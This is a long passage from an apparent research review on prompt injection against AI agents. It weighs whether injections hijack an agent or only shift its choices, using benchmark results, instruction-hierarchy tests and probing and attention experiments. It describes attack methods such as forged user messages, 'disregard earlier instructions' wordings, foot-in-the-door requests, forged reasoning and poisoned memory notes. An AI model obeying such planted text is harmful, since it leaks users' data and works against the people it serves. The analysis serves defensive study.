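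The competition is more informative about single cases because Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks. These attacks did not always work again on the same model. Success rates on the reruns were at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models, which had been among the hardest to attack. The rates for those models would have been a few per cent at most if the original successes had been pure luck, and close to 100% if the text, the model and the scenario fully determined the outcome.

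Some texts must therefore have had an intermediate chance of success, unlike nearly all cases in Jev. Part of the variation comes from the test, because language models simulated the tools in some scenarios and usually judged the final reply. Random token sampling probably accounts for much of the rest. Intermediate rates fit either influence or a takeover that succeeds or fails by chance on each run.

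Attacks also varied in strength. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models to attack, worked on Opus 4.5. We would expect roughly this pattern if each text had a strength, each model had a resistance, and the log-odds of success depended on the difference. This is good evidence that the effect of planted text comes in degrees, but it doesn't show whether a strong text makes one action more likely or makes the agent more likely to switch to the attacker's side.

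### What repeated attempts can show about one case

AI companies sometimes publish how success grows when an attacker keeps trying. If the attack has a chance *pᵢ* of working on each try in case *i*, and the tries are independent, the share of cases in which it works at least once in *k* tries is

share(k) = average over cases of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

The success rate on the first try gives the average of the *pᵢ*. Success rates on later tries show how much the *pᵢ* differ, because attacks succeed early on the easy cases, leaving mostly hard ones.

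VentureBeat reports attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt in every case had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 85% by the tenth attempt and been close to 100% long before the 200th, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts.

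Newer Claude models are far more resistant. *Section 8*, a page of unofficial notes on the system card (the developer's report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that first attempts against that model succeeded 0.43% of the time in computer use. It also reports that attackers breached 1 of 148 browser environments, compared with 80% for Opus 4.6. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, The Decoder reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. Anthropic has since replaced both models, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and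 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

Even if attackers fail in all 129 scenarios of a test, they might still succeed in about 2% of similar scenarios. Scenarios that differ from the tested ones could be easier to attack.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. These single scores don't show how an attacker's chance of success changes with repeated tries. If every indirect attack had the same 2.87% chance of success on each try, an attacker with 15 independent tries would succeed about 35% of the time. If the model instead always failed in 2.87% of cases and never failed in the rest, trying 15 times in the same case would work no better than trying once. The 97.13% score is consistent with both possibilities, which carry very different risks for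 someone running an agent.

The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one it knows of to have recorded successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. If other tests found no successful attacks, their scenarios may have been too easy for the model, and their success rates of zero are weak evidence of how close it came to taking the harmful action.

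Even a detailed curve describes a single case only if the attacker repeats the same text. If the attacker revises the text after each failure, success on the 40th try may mean that the 40th text was better or that an unlikely event finally happened. Rerunning that text many times in the same case, as Dziemian and colleagues began to do, would help distinguish these explanations by measuring the text's chance of success. It would not show what changed in the agent on the runs where the text worked. An agent that was slightly more likely than not to upload a file and one that had stopped working for its user altogether could both produce the same upload.

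## Does an injected agent stop following its user?

An agent's actions in the rest of its run can help distinguish these two cases. Zhu and colleagues make the hijack account's boldest claim, that the agent undergoes a "state collapse" after which the user's request no longer affects what it does. If they are right, an agent that has just emailed a security code to a stranger should drop the user's task, unless the planted text tells it to carry on.

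### The attacker's goal, the user's task and both

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) can test whether an injected agent stops following its user because it scores the user's task and the attacker's goal separately. It simulates four settings: office work (Workspace), Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. The 97 user tasks include counting a day's appointments and paying a bill, and the 27 attacker goals include emailing a security code to a stranger. Combining them gives 629 test cases. After each run, short programs inspect the simulated mailbox, calendar or bank account to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too.

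An agent can carry out an injected instruction and still finish its user's task. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened in 510 AgentDojo cases on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using the benchmark's standard planted texts. The attack succeeded in 32.9% of cases, and the agent finished the user's task in 71.4%. Those two rates are compatible with an overlap of anything from 4.3% to 32.9%, so Chen and colleagues counted the cases in which both happened and found 21.0%. The agent therefore finished the user's task in about 64% of successful attacks.

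They tested three other models in the same way. The last two columns below follow from their rates.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Both succeeded | User's task finished, given a successful attack | User's task finished, given a failed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 21.0% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 10.2% | 39% | 82% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 8.2% | 51% | 63% |
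| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 7.3% | 63% | 65% |

These agents fail many user tasks even when the attack fails, so the last column is a fairer benchmark than 100%. GLM-5.1 completed user tasks at nearly the same rate when the attack succeeded as when it failed, while Qwen3.5-27B completed them at about half the rate.

The differences between settings are larger. Adding up the four models gives the following.

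| Setting | Attack succeeded | User's task finished, given a successful attack | User's task finished, given a failed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 37% | 42% | 47% |
| Slack | 25% | 88% | 78% |
| Travel | 11% | 12% | 55% |
| Workspace | 9% | 14% | 87% |

About four-fifths of the successful attacks were in Banking and Slack, where agents finished the user's task roughly as often as when the attack failed. The exception was Qwen3.5-27B in Banking, which finished the task in 31% of cases when the attack succeeded and 65% when it failed. The overall pattern suggests that a successful injection doesn't always stop an agent from doing the user's task.

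The results in Travel and Workspace look much more like a takeover. But those settings had only 84 successful attacks, and the scoring may exaggerate how often the agent failed to do the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as solved only if there were no adversarial side effects, and their programs compare the mailbox or calendar before and after the run. An unwanted email could therefore make the task count as failed even if the agent did it. Attacks may also succeed more often on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once, so we can't use their figures to tell these explanations apart.

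### When the planted text asks for both

One of the standard texts does tell the agent to carry on with the user's task. AgentDojo's strongest wording poses as a message from the user. It asks the agent to do the attacker's task first and then return to the original one. Against GPT-4o it succeeded 47.7% of the time, while three other wordings succeeded between 4% and 6% of the time. (One table in *AgentDojo* prints 57.7% for the strongest wording, which must be a misprint, because it exceeds the score for choosing the best wording in each case.)

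Chen and colleagues' standard texts use this wording and four others in equal numbers. If this wording was also the most effective against newer models, the agent may just have been obeying the attacker in many of the joint successes, and we could learn little from the 64% about whether the user still mattered.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, that cannot be the whole explanation. Each wording appeared in 33 Slack cases and 26 Banking cases, but the agent did both tasks in 61 Slack cases and 40 Banking cases. At least 42 of its 107 joint successes (28 in Slack and 14 in Banking) must therefore have involved one of the other four wordings. Two of those four order the agent to disregard its earlier instructions, although the pooled score doesn't show how many of the 42 they produced. For the other three models, the same arithmetic gives a minimum of zero or one.

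The same agent can look more or less hijacked depending on the planted text, which affects how often the agent still finishes the user's task. When Chen and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V4-Flash with texts from AgentVigil, an automated method, the attack succeeded more often (39.2%), but the agent finished the user's task in only 42% of the successes.

Debenedetti and colleagues also varied the names in their strongest attack wording. Without names, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 45.8% of the time. Signing it with the wrong user's name cut the success rate to 23.2%, and addressing it to the wrong model had almost the same effect. This suggests that the text worked partly by passing for a message from the user, so the agent may still have been trying to obey its user.

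### Which requests succeed

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker asks for. Debenedetti and colleagues report that attacks rarely worked when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks worked best in Banking and Slack. They suggest this is probably because the attacker's goals there look more like ordinary requests. The same pattern appeared in the coding tests in *Where You Inject Matters*, and the influence account predicts it.

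The differences between settings have other possible explanations. In Slack, 92% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, which Debenedetti and colleagues attribute to how much of the tool output the attacker controlled. Control over the text and resemblance to ordinary work both vary across settings, and their effects are hard to separate with only 27 attacker goals.

Some goals may also fail because they are difficult. One Travel goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, but it often did one. An agent that fully obeyed the attacker should have attempted both, though it might have lost track of a long task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points to a useful control in AgentDojo: giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent completes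 the goal for the user but not for the attacker, the failure isn't due to difficulty.

None of these benchmarks includes the full test of prior inclination. The Gray Swan competition doesn't either, because Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions close to the user's task. For an agent sorting email, for example, the harmful action was marking a message about a contract deadline as read. They left it to later work to vary how closely the harmful action matched the task.

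### A ranking that fails without an attacker

The hijack account assumes that the agent had a working hierarchy for the attacker to overturn. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow the hierarchy when nobody is attacking them. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible instructions, such as writing at least ten sentences or fewer than five. The system message contained one instruction, and the user's message contained the task and the other instruction. Using each pair in both arrangements gave 1,200 cases, and a program could check every answer.

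The six models, all from 2024, followed a single instruction 75% to 91% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When the user's message contradicted the system message, they obeyed the system message only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time, averaged over several versions of the test. GPT-4o, one of the better models, averaged 40.8%.

The models' choices depended heavily on what the instructions were. Geng and colleagues measured each model's preferences by putting both instructions in the user's message, so that neither outranked the other. Every model preferred lowercase to capitals, and answers with more sentences to answers with very few. These preferences, many of them strong, often overrode the ranking.

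A weighted preference would produce this result. Suppose the log-odds of obeying the system message are

log-odds(obey system) = r + b

where *r* is the weight of the system role and *b* is the model's preference for the instruction the system message happens to contain. If the role triples the odds, and the model prefers lowercase to capitals by nine to one, it will obey a system message asking for lowercase about 96% of the time and one asking for capitals only 25% of the time. Someone who saw only the lowercase cases would think the hierarchy was solid. Someone who saw only the others would think that something had broken it. The weight *r* is the same in both. (Geng and colleagues did not fit this formula, and the numbers are illustrative.)

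Explicit guidance about which instruction to follow affected obedience more than the role label did. Llama-70B's obedience rose from 14.2% to 75.8% when the system message included a numbered list of the two instructions and a statement of which should take priority, and to 79.7% when the same guidance was in the user's message. If the role itself carried much authority, the guidance should have been less effective in the user's message, which is less trusted.

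GPT-4o seemed closer to following a rule when it openly noted the conflict between the system's and user's instructions, which it did in 12% of its answers. In those answers, it almost never followed the user's instruction over the system's. But it often satisfied neither, so noticing the conflict didn't reliably lead it to obey the system message.

These experiments involved no tools or attackers, and the instructions were about formatting. The system message also always came before the user's, and Laddha and colleagues found that position matters. A model might prioritize a security rule more reliably than a rule about capital letters. But these models disobeyed the higher-ranking instruction more often than not with no attacker present, so a disobeyed instruction is weak evidence of a takeover.

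### An absolute rule or a heavier weight

OpenAI's researchers have defined what a real hierarchy would be. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo and colleagues start with the set of all possible replies and go through the roles from the most trusted to the least. Each role's instructions remove the replies that violate them. If an instruction would leave no replies at all, the model should ignore it. Writing B for the set of replies still allowed and C for the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, the rule is

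new B = B ∩ C if any reply is in both sets; otherwise B stays as it was

This ranking is absolute, so a tool output can never outweigh a conflicting system message, however persuasive or well disguised the output is. For the log-odds formula above to represent this, *r* would have to be infinite.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts while another model wrote new attacks against it. They kept the tasks easy, such as including a given word or withholding a PIN, so that failure would mean the model had resolved the conflict wrongly, not that the task was too hard. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden and penalised refusals, because a model that refused everything would otherwise score well.

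The average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, an increase of about 1.1 in log-odds. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 remote workers, who could revise their texts, to attack both versions of the model. The workers broke 36.2% of the tasks on the original model and 11.7% on the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained model (52 instead of 33). The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

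The gains were also uneven. On one internal set of conversations, the score for system-user conflicts rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the score for system-developer conflicts stayed at 0.86. The trained model got a perfect score on an internal injection test with a fixed list of attacks, up from 0.44, but on another public test its score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Training seems to have made the model give more weight to higher roles, by an amount that depended on the roles and the type of conflict. If it had taught the model the absolute rule, all of these scores should have approached 1.

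The scores alone can't exclude the hijack account, because the trained model could apply an absolute rule that attacks occasionally switch off. But this explanation requires a hidden switch for every type of conflict, each with its own failure rate. A finite weight would only have to be larger in some cases than in others.

### Does obeying once lead to obeying again?

If an injection changes whom the agent works for, then after obeying an attacker once, the agent should be more likely to obey that attacker again, even on an unrelated matter.

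Nakash, Kour and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Breaking ReAct Agents* (2024). They ran the 510 direct-harm cases from InjecAgent on agents that write out a thought before each action. In one condition the planted text contained only the harmful request, and in another it also contained a harmless, unrelated request, such as a simple calculation. They named the technique after the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small favour become more likely to agree to a large one.

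| Model | Harmful request alone | With a harmless request added |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 30.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 70.5% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3 | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 54.1% |

The average rose from 41.9% to 76.4%, and the harmless request raised the log-odds by 1.5 to 2.4 in every model. At first this looks like a takeover, because the agent obeys a trivial order and then a serious one.

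But Nakash and colleagues also varied the order of the two requests in the text independently of the order in which the agent was to carry them out. Putting the harmless request first in the text made a difference of 13.1 percentage points, while having the agent carry it out first made a difference of only 4.6. Llama-3 was most vulnerable when the harmless request appeared first in the text but was to be carried out second. If obeying the harmless request had switched the agent's allegiance, the order of the actions should have mattered more. The harmless request may instead have made the whole planted text look more like a normal part of the job.

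The researchers also inserted a thought in which the agent already intended to carry out the harmful request. With this thought in place, attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time on average, even without the harmless request. Once such a sentence is in the input, the natural continuation is to act on it. An attack could therefore look like a lasting change in the agent, although only the text it is continuing has changed.

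Newer agents often obey once and then stop. Chen and colleagues also ran 128 of InjecAgent's two-step data-stealing cases. With the standard texts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash retrieved the data in 24 cases but sent it in only 6, and Qwen3.5-27B retrieved it in 19 and sent it in 9. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was able to do both steps, since it sent the data in 115 of the 128 cases when Chen and colleagues used rewritten texts. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned agents always sent the data once they had it, so an agent that obeys the first step may or may not complete the second.

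An experiment suggests that ordinary workplace pressure can make an agent either less or more likely to follow a rule later. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) put agents under pressure from an employee to break a rule, then tested them again in the next turn. After breaking the rule under cost pressure, a Kimi model followed it again only 20% of the time when given a neutral prompt, compared with 62% after a violation without such pressure. But a DeepSeek model that had resisted a manager's pressure resisted in the next turn 95% of the time, compared with 25% when the first turn had no pressure.

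The paper attributes both results to commitment, an agent's tendency to stick to a position it has taken. Selection may explain part of them, since the runs that withstood strong pressure were probably those where the agent was already most resistant. In any case, no takeover is involved when an earlier refusal makes later refusals more likely, and the same mechanism could explain why earlier obedience makes later obedience more likely.

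### Poisoned memory

Some injections last a long time. Many agents save notes from one session to read in later ones, and an attacker can plant a false note among them. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported on an analysis by the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored "fact" that an agent trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later.

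*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that the effect of an injected instruction did not generally weaken over later harmless interactions, although results varied between agents and scenarios. The two agents tested also remained highly useful to their users in every version of the attack compared. An agent can therefore retain an attacker's instruction for a long time and still do its normal work well.

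The instruction can persist without the agent ceasing to follow its user. The agent's software puts the saved note back into the input, and the model processes it like any other text. The model itself hasn't changed, and deleting the note would remove the instruction. The note's effect also depends on its details. *MemHarmBench* (2026) compared matched cases that differed in one cue. In an agent called OpenClaw, 36 decisions moved towards the attacker and 6 moved away. In Claude Code, 30 moved towards the attacker and 6 moved away. A single cue would probably matter less if the attacker already controlled the agent.

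Influence can also last through a conversation while the agent keeps responding to its user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) studied planted text that favoured a particular option. In all five set-ups, agents kept steering users towards that option 16 to 68 percentage points more often than they did without the text. They also did so 8 to 40 points more often after the user had objected. The agents answered the objections and used the answers to continue the attacker's argument. This may be worse for the user than an agent that ignores them, because the conversation would seem normal. The user's words still had an effect, since the agent adapted what it wrote to them.

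### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have run the decisive test of a lasting takeover. It would plant one request and, several steps later, an unrelated request in a different document. It would then measure whether agents that obeyed the first request are more likely to obey the second than agents that read the first and ignored it. AgentDojo did not originally cover sessions in which a user gives several tasks in a row, and Dziemian and colleagues gave each attacker a single turn.

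Comparing runs where the agent obeyed the injection with runs where it didn't would be misleading, because some cases are easier to attack throughout. A better design would copy a run at the moment of decision, write obedience into one copy and refusal into the other, and continue both. Researchers could then delete the earlier injected text from some copies to see whether any effect of obeying remains without it.

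They should also vary who makes the later request. If the agent now works for the original attacker, it should become more obedient to that attacker but not to an unrelated stranger, and it should give less weight to a new instruction from the user. If the earlier injection only made the agent more likely to act on planted text, it should comply more with requests from any stranger and give the user's new instruction about as much weight as before.

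## What happens inside a model when an injection succeeds?

An agent that has started working for the attacker and an agent that was influenced just enough to take one bad action can send the same email, but the computation behind the email might differ. Researchers can check this in open models, because they can read the numbers a model computes and change some of them while it runs.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 64 of them in the Qwen3.5-27B model that Chen and colleagues attacked. In each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. At first the list encodes little more than the token itself, and later layers add information about the context. Attention carries this information between tokens. For each token, it gives every earlier token a weight and mixes in their information in proportion to those weights. When an agent is about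 to reply, the weights on the user's request and on the planted text affect how much each contributes.

A probe is a simple formula for reading information out of a hidden state. A researcher takes hidden states from two known kinds of text and finds a weighted sum of their numbers that is high for one kind and low for the other. If the formula also works on new text, the hidden state contains the information, though the model may not use it.

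### Whose words does the text resemble?

Ye and colleagues built probes to measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on 250 passages of ordinary web text, putting each passage under five labels in turn: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's reply. Because the words stayed the same, the probes could learn only how the label changes the hidden states. In real conversations, the user's text carries the user label and also sounds like a user, so a probe could learn either. For any token, the probes give a probability for each role. The probability for the user role is the "user score", and the probability for the model's reasoning is the "reasoning score".

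They tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct labels and 83% with every label removed. When they put the whole conversation under the user's label, its reasoning score was again 85%, and its user score was 2%.

A larger test, using 200 conversations and four models, came closer to prompt injection. Ye and colleagues moved user-written text under the tool label. The text's user score fell from 84–100% to 76–88%, whereas it should have fallen to nearly zero if the label governed how the models represented the text. The label had some effect, but the writing style had far more, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion.

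The probes show that style and labels shift hidden states in a similar direction, and that style shifts them more. However, a cleaner record of the label could exist elsewhere in the hidden state that these probes miss.

Position can have the same effect as style. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the input had a system score near 100%, while a real system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. This may partly explain why the order of instructions mattered so much in Laddha and colleagues' forecasts. Ye and colleagues also used the system and user scores to predict which instruction would win in 160 of the conflicts that Geng and colleagues had designed. Predictions from these scores had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for predictions from text length. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one,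 so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Role confusion and success rates

Ye and colleagues then tested whether role confusion predicts successful attacks. In a chat setting, they tried each of 313 harmful requests twice, once with forged reasoning in the model's own style and once with a plain-prose version of that reasoning, for a total of 626 attempts. They grouped the attempts by the reasoning score of the forged text. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% of the time in the highest.

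The researchers made 1,000 injection attempts against agents, all running on gpt-oss-20b. Every attempt hid the same command, to upload a file of secrets, in a web page that the agent had to summarise. Only the text around the command changed. Some of the 212 versions of this text claimed that the user had written the command, some imitated the conversation format of other models, and some were filler. The researchers measured the user score of the command alone, excluding the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

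They also fitted a formula for the log-odds of success. After adjusting for the role that the wrapping claimed, a rise of 10 percentage points in the user score added about 0.6 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds by about 1.8. The formula has the same form as the influence account, but the researchers set that form by choosing this statistical method, so the fit isn't independent support for the account.

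Some of these comparisons show that style causally affects whether an attack succeeds. Rewriting the forged reasoning in plain prose made most of the attacks fail. Partial rewrites had smaller effects, which the table lists by reasoning score.

| What the rewrite removed | Reasoning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| The most typical phrase | 65% | 42% |
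| The five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| The clipped sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

The agent test also showed causation in one respect, the effect of the wrappings. The researchers chose them at random, so if one wrapping reliably worked better than another, the wrapping caused the difference.

The link between role score and attack success is still a correlation. Ye and colleagues changed the score only by changing the text, so a wrapping that imitates a user's message may raise the user score and also help the attack in some other way. The range from 9% to 90% in the chat test also partly repeats the rewriting result, since the low-scoring attempts must have been mostly plain rewrites, which rarely worked.

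A smoothly rising success rate does not show that anything gradual happens within one attempt. The model might treat each command either entirely as the user's words or entirely as part of a web page, and the wrapping might change only how often each happens. Average role scores are ambiguous in the same way. In a related set of 100 attacks, the planted commands had an average user score of 51% and an average tool score of 33%. Those averages could mean that each command looked like a blend of user and tool text, or that about half of the tokens looked entirely like the user's.

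The researchers' language fits both takeover and influence. In their paper, they call the mechanism a "representational hijack", but in a later summary, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, they refer to "the continuous nature of role boundaries".

### The case for a threshold

Chen and colleagues also looked inside a model and concluded that there is an abrupt threshold between refusing an injection and complying with it. They based this on 90 AgentDojo cases on Qwen3.5-27B, of which 28 had succeeded, 30 had partly succeeded and 32 had failed. For each case, they measured how widely the model spread its probabilities over the possible next tokens just before it replied. The model put most of the probability on a few tokens in both the successes and the failures, but was much less certain in the partial cases.

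The influence account predicts the same pattern. A model is confident when it gives an action either a 95% or a 5% chance, and it is least certain near 50%. If researchers sort cases by outcome, most successes will come from the high end and most failures from the low end, whether or not a threshold exists. If there were a threshold, few cases would fall in the middle, but this sample can't show how common those cases are because Chen and colleagues chose similar numbers of successes and failures. They also measured confidence only in the first token of the reply, not in the whole action.

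Their evidence about attention is more useful because it includes interventions. In the successful cases, the model gave more attention to the planted text in layers 31 to 47. When they blocked that attention in five of those layers while the model generated its reply, the attacker's tool call disappeared in 9 of the 28 successful cases (32%). Blocking it in earlier layers removed the call in 4 cases (14%), and blocking it in later layers did so in 3 (11%).

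The attack went ahead in 19 of the 28 cases despite the block. The planted text could still have affected the reply through other layers, or through later tokens that had already picked up its content. The advantage of the middle layers is also uncertain. All three tests used the same 28 cases. Even if the nine cases stopped by the middle-layer block included every case the early block stopped, a standard paired test of 9 against 4 gives p = 0.06. The researchers had also picked the five layers because successes and failures differed most there.

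Next they raised or lowered the model's attention to the planted text by adding to or subtracting from that text's attention scores. Adding 1 multiplies the planted text's weight relative to the other text by about 2.7, and adding 10 multiplies it by about 22,000. Subtracting the same number divides the weight by the same factor.

| Size of the change | Successful attacks that a decrease stopped | Failed attacks that worked after an increase | Partial attacks that worked after an increase |
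|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 28 | 5 of 32 | 1 of 30 |
| 2 | 2 of 28 | 7 of 32 | 2 of 30 |
| 5 | 6 of 28 | 8 of 32 | 7 of 30 |
| 10 | 10 of 28 | 15 of 32 | 12 of 30 |

This is good evidence that attention to the planted text helps cause compliance, but poor evidence of a sharp threshold. Chen and colleagues describe a sudden transition in the partial attacks, but the gaps between the settings they tested also widen. For each unit of change in the setting, the number of partial attacks that started to work rose by between 1 and 1.7 throughout, which is close to a straight line. Individual attacks may still have switched abruptly from failing to working at different settings, which an average over 30 cases would hide.

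An increase of 10 should make those five layers attend almost entirely to the planted text wherever they draw on it at all, yet 17 of the 32 failed attacks still failed, so attention alone evidently doesn't determine the outcome. An increase of 1 was enough to make five of the failed attacks work, which suggests that some of the failures had probably come close to succeeding.

These findings all come from one model and 90 selected cases. Chen and colleagues say that other models may not have the same attention pattern or threshold.

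### Can success and failure look alike inside?

Chen and colleagues also compared the hidden states from successful and failed injections and found them nearly identical. The two groups' average states had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. Chen and colleagues concluded that compliance depends on where attention goes, not on how the model represents the situation. That seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who could predict success from the representation.

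However, the two groups measured different things. Ye and colleagues took their role scores from the planted text itself, while Chen and colleagues used the last token before the reply, several steps removed from that text. A cosine similarity of 0.95 also allows a larger difference than it seems to. If two vectors with that similarity have the same length, the difference between them is √(2 × (1 − 0.95)), or about 32%, of that length. A probe can detect even a small difference if its direction is consistent.

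*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that small differences at the last token can decide the outcome. The researchers told models to act as a shop's customer-service assistant, then attacked them with messages telling them to drop the role. When a model complied, they reran it and replaced its hidden state at the last token of the prompt with the average state from runs in which it had resisted. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the swap had little effect in the first 18 layers, but at layer 24 it turned compliance into resistance about 90% of the time. Changing the state along only eight of 2,560 directions still produced resistance 81% of the time.

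Wen and colleagues also ran the most informative test for the dispute over takeover and influence, using prompts to which the model sometimes gave in and sometimes didn't. A model that reads the same prompt twice arrives at essentially the same hidden state, so these runs could diverge only afterwards, when the software drew tokens at random. Without intervention, the model resisted 57% of the time. It resisted 93% of the time with the average resistant state at layer 24, 54% with the average compliant state, and 15% with a random change of the same size. So no takeover had happened by the time the model finished reading these prompts. Its state made compliance fairly likely, and the researchers could make compliance less likely by changing that state.

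That result is for direct attacks on a small chat model, and the method works much less well elsewhere. On attacks with more varied wording, the swap reversed only about 12% of cases. On a large set of instructions hidden in retrieved text, it did no better than a random change, although hidden states taken from direct attacks worked well in a small separate test. In agents, no single token controlled the outcome. Compliance may instead build up over many tokens, which would also explain why Chen and colleagues changed only one or two of 28 outcomes when they swapped hidden states between the first and last versions of each attack.

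A signal may predict the outcome well but have little effect on it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between system and user instructions on matters such as output format. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction based only on the type of conflict and its wording. On a subset of four conflicts, the model obeyed the system message 13% of the time. Pushing its hidden states in the direction that best separated the outcomes raised that rate to only 16%. Pushing them in a different direction, the average of four narrower probes, raised the rate to 40%, 46% and then 53% as the push grew stronger. The rise was gradual on average, but two of the eight combinations tested stayed near zero.

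Role scores may likewise be a reliable sign that an attack will probably work without causing it to work. Only an experiment that changes the scores directly would settle whether they are a cause.

### Which signals track success?

A model's hidden states can reveal that an injection is present even when the model obeys it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether the latest tool result contained an injection, using the hidden state just before the agent's next message. On tasks, attacks and instructions absent from their training data, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 across eight models, including the one that Chen and colleagues analysed. When the researchers had another model rewrite attacks on Qwen3-8B until they succeeded, the probe still scored 0.999.

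This fits poorly with a strict version of role confusion, in which the agent takes the planted text for the user's words. In that case, its hidden state should contain little sign that anything was wrong. The probe might be responding to typical attack wording, but Dong and colleagues also gave the models pairs of statements to choose between, to see which ones tracked the probe's scores. For Qwen3.5-27B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. That suggests the model still had some record of where the text came from.

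In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) re-examined five internal signals that researchers had proposed or that could serve as injection detectors. A probe can score well by detecting an irrelevant difference between the attacks and the harmless texts, such as their layout, so Gupta and Tembey put 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts into an identical template, with the same system message and field names. They then used AUROC to measure how well each signal distinguished attacks from the harmless texts, with separate scores for successful and failed attacks.

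| Signal | Qwen3.6, successful | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, successful | Gemma 4, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifted from the task to the outside text | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role score of the outside text | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Exposure probe of the kind Dong and colleagues built | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Probe for the presence of an injection | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
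| Attack-related concepts in the hidden states | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Attention and role scores were still stronger for attacks that worked after the matching. The last two signals were stronger for attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant attack is easy to reject because it is easy to recognise, while a subtle one leaves a weaker trace and affects the reply more.

The result for role scores is less certain than the one for attention. The gap between successful and failed attacks was only about 0.05 on Gemma 4. Gupta and Tembey measured how much the planted text resembled a system message, while the original agent test measured how much it resembled the user's words, so their result is related evidence rather than a replication.

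Texts in the same template can still differ in length and wording, and a longer planted text may draw more attention regardless of its content. The researchers had also strengthened some of the successful attacks by adding a line that claimed authority for the planted request. These made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma 4, which could have inflated the scores there. They made up only 53 of 800 on Qwen3.6, where the attention gap was just as large, so they probably don't explain the gap. As with the original role scores, nobody changed the signals to see whether the outcome changed.

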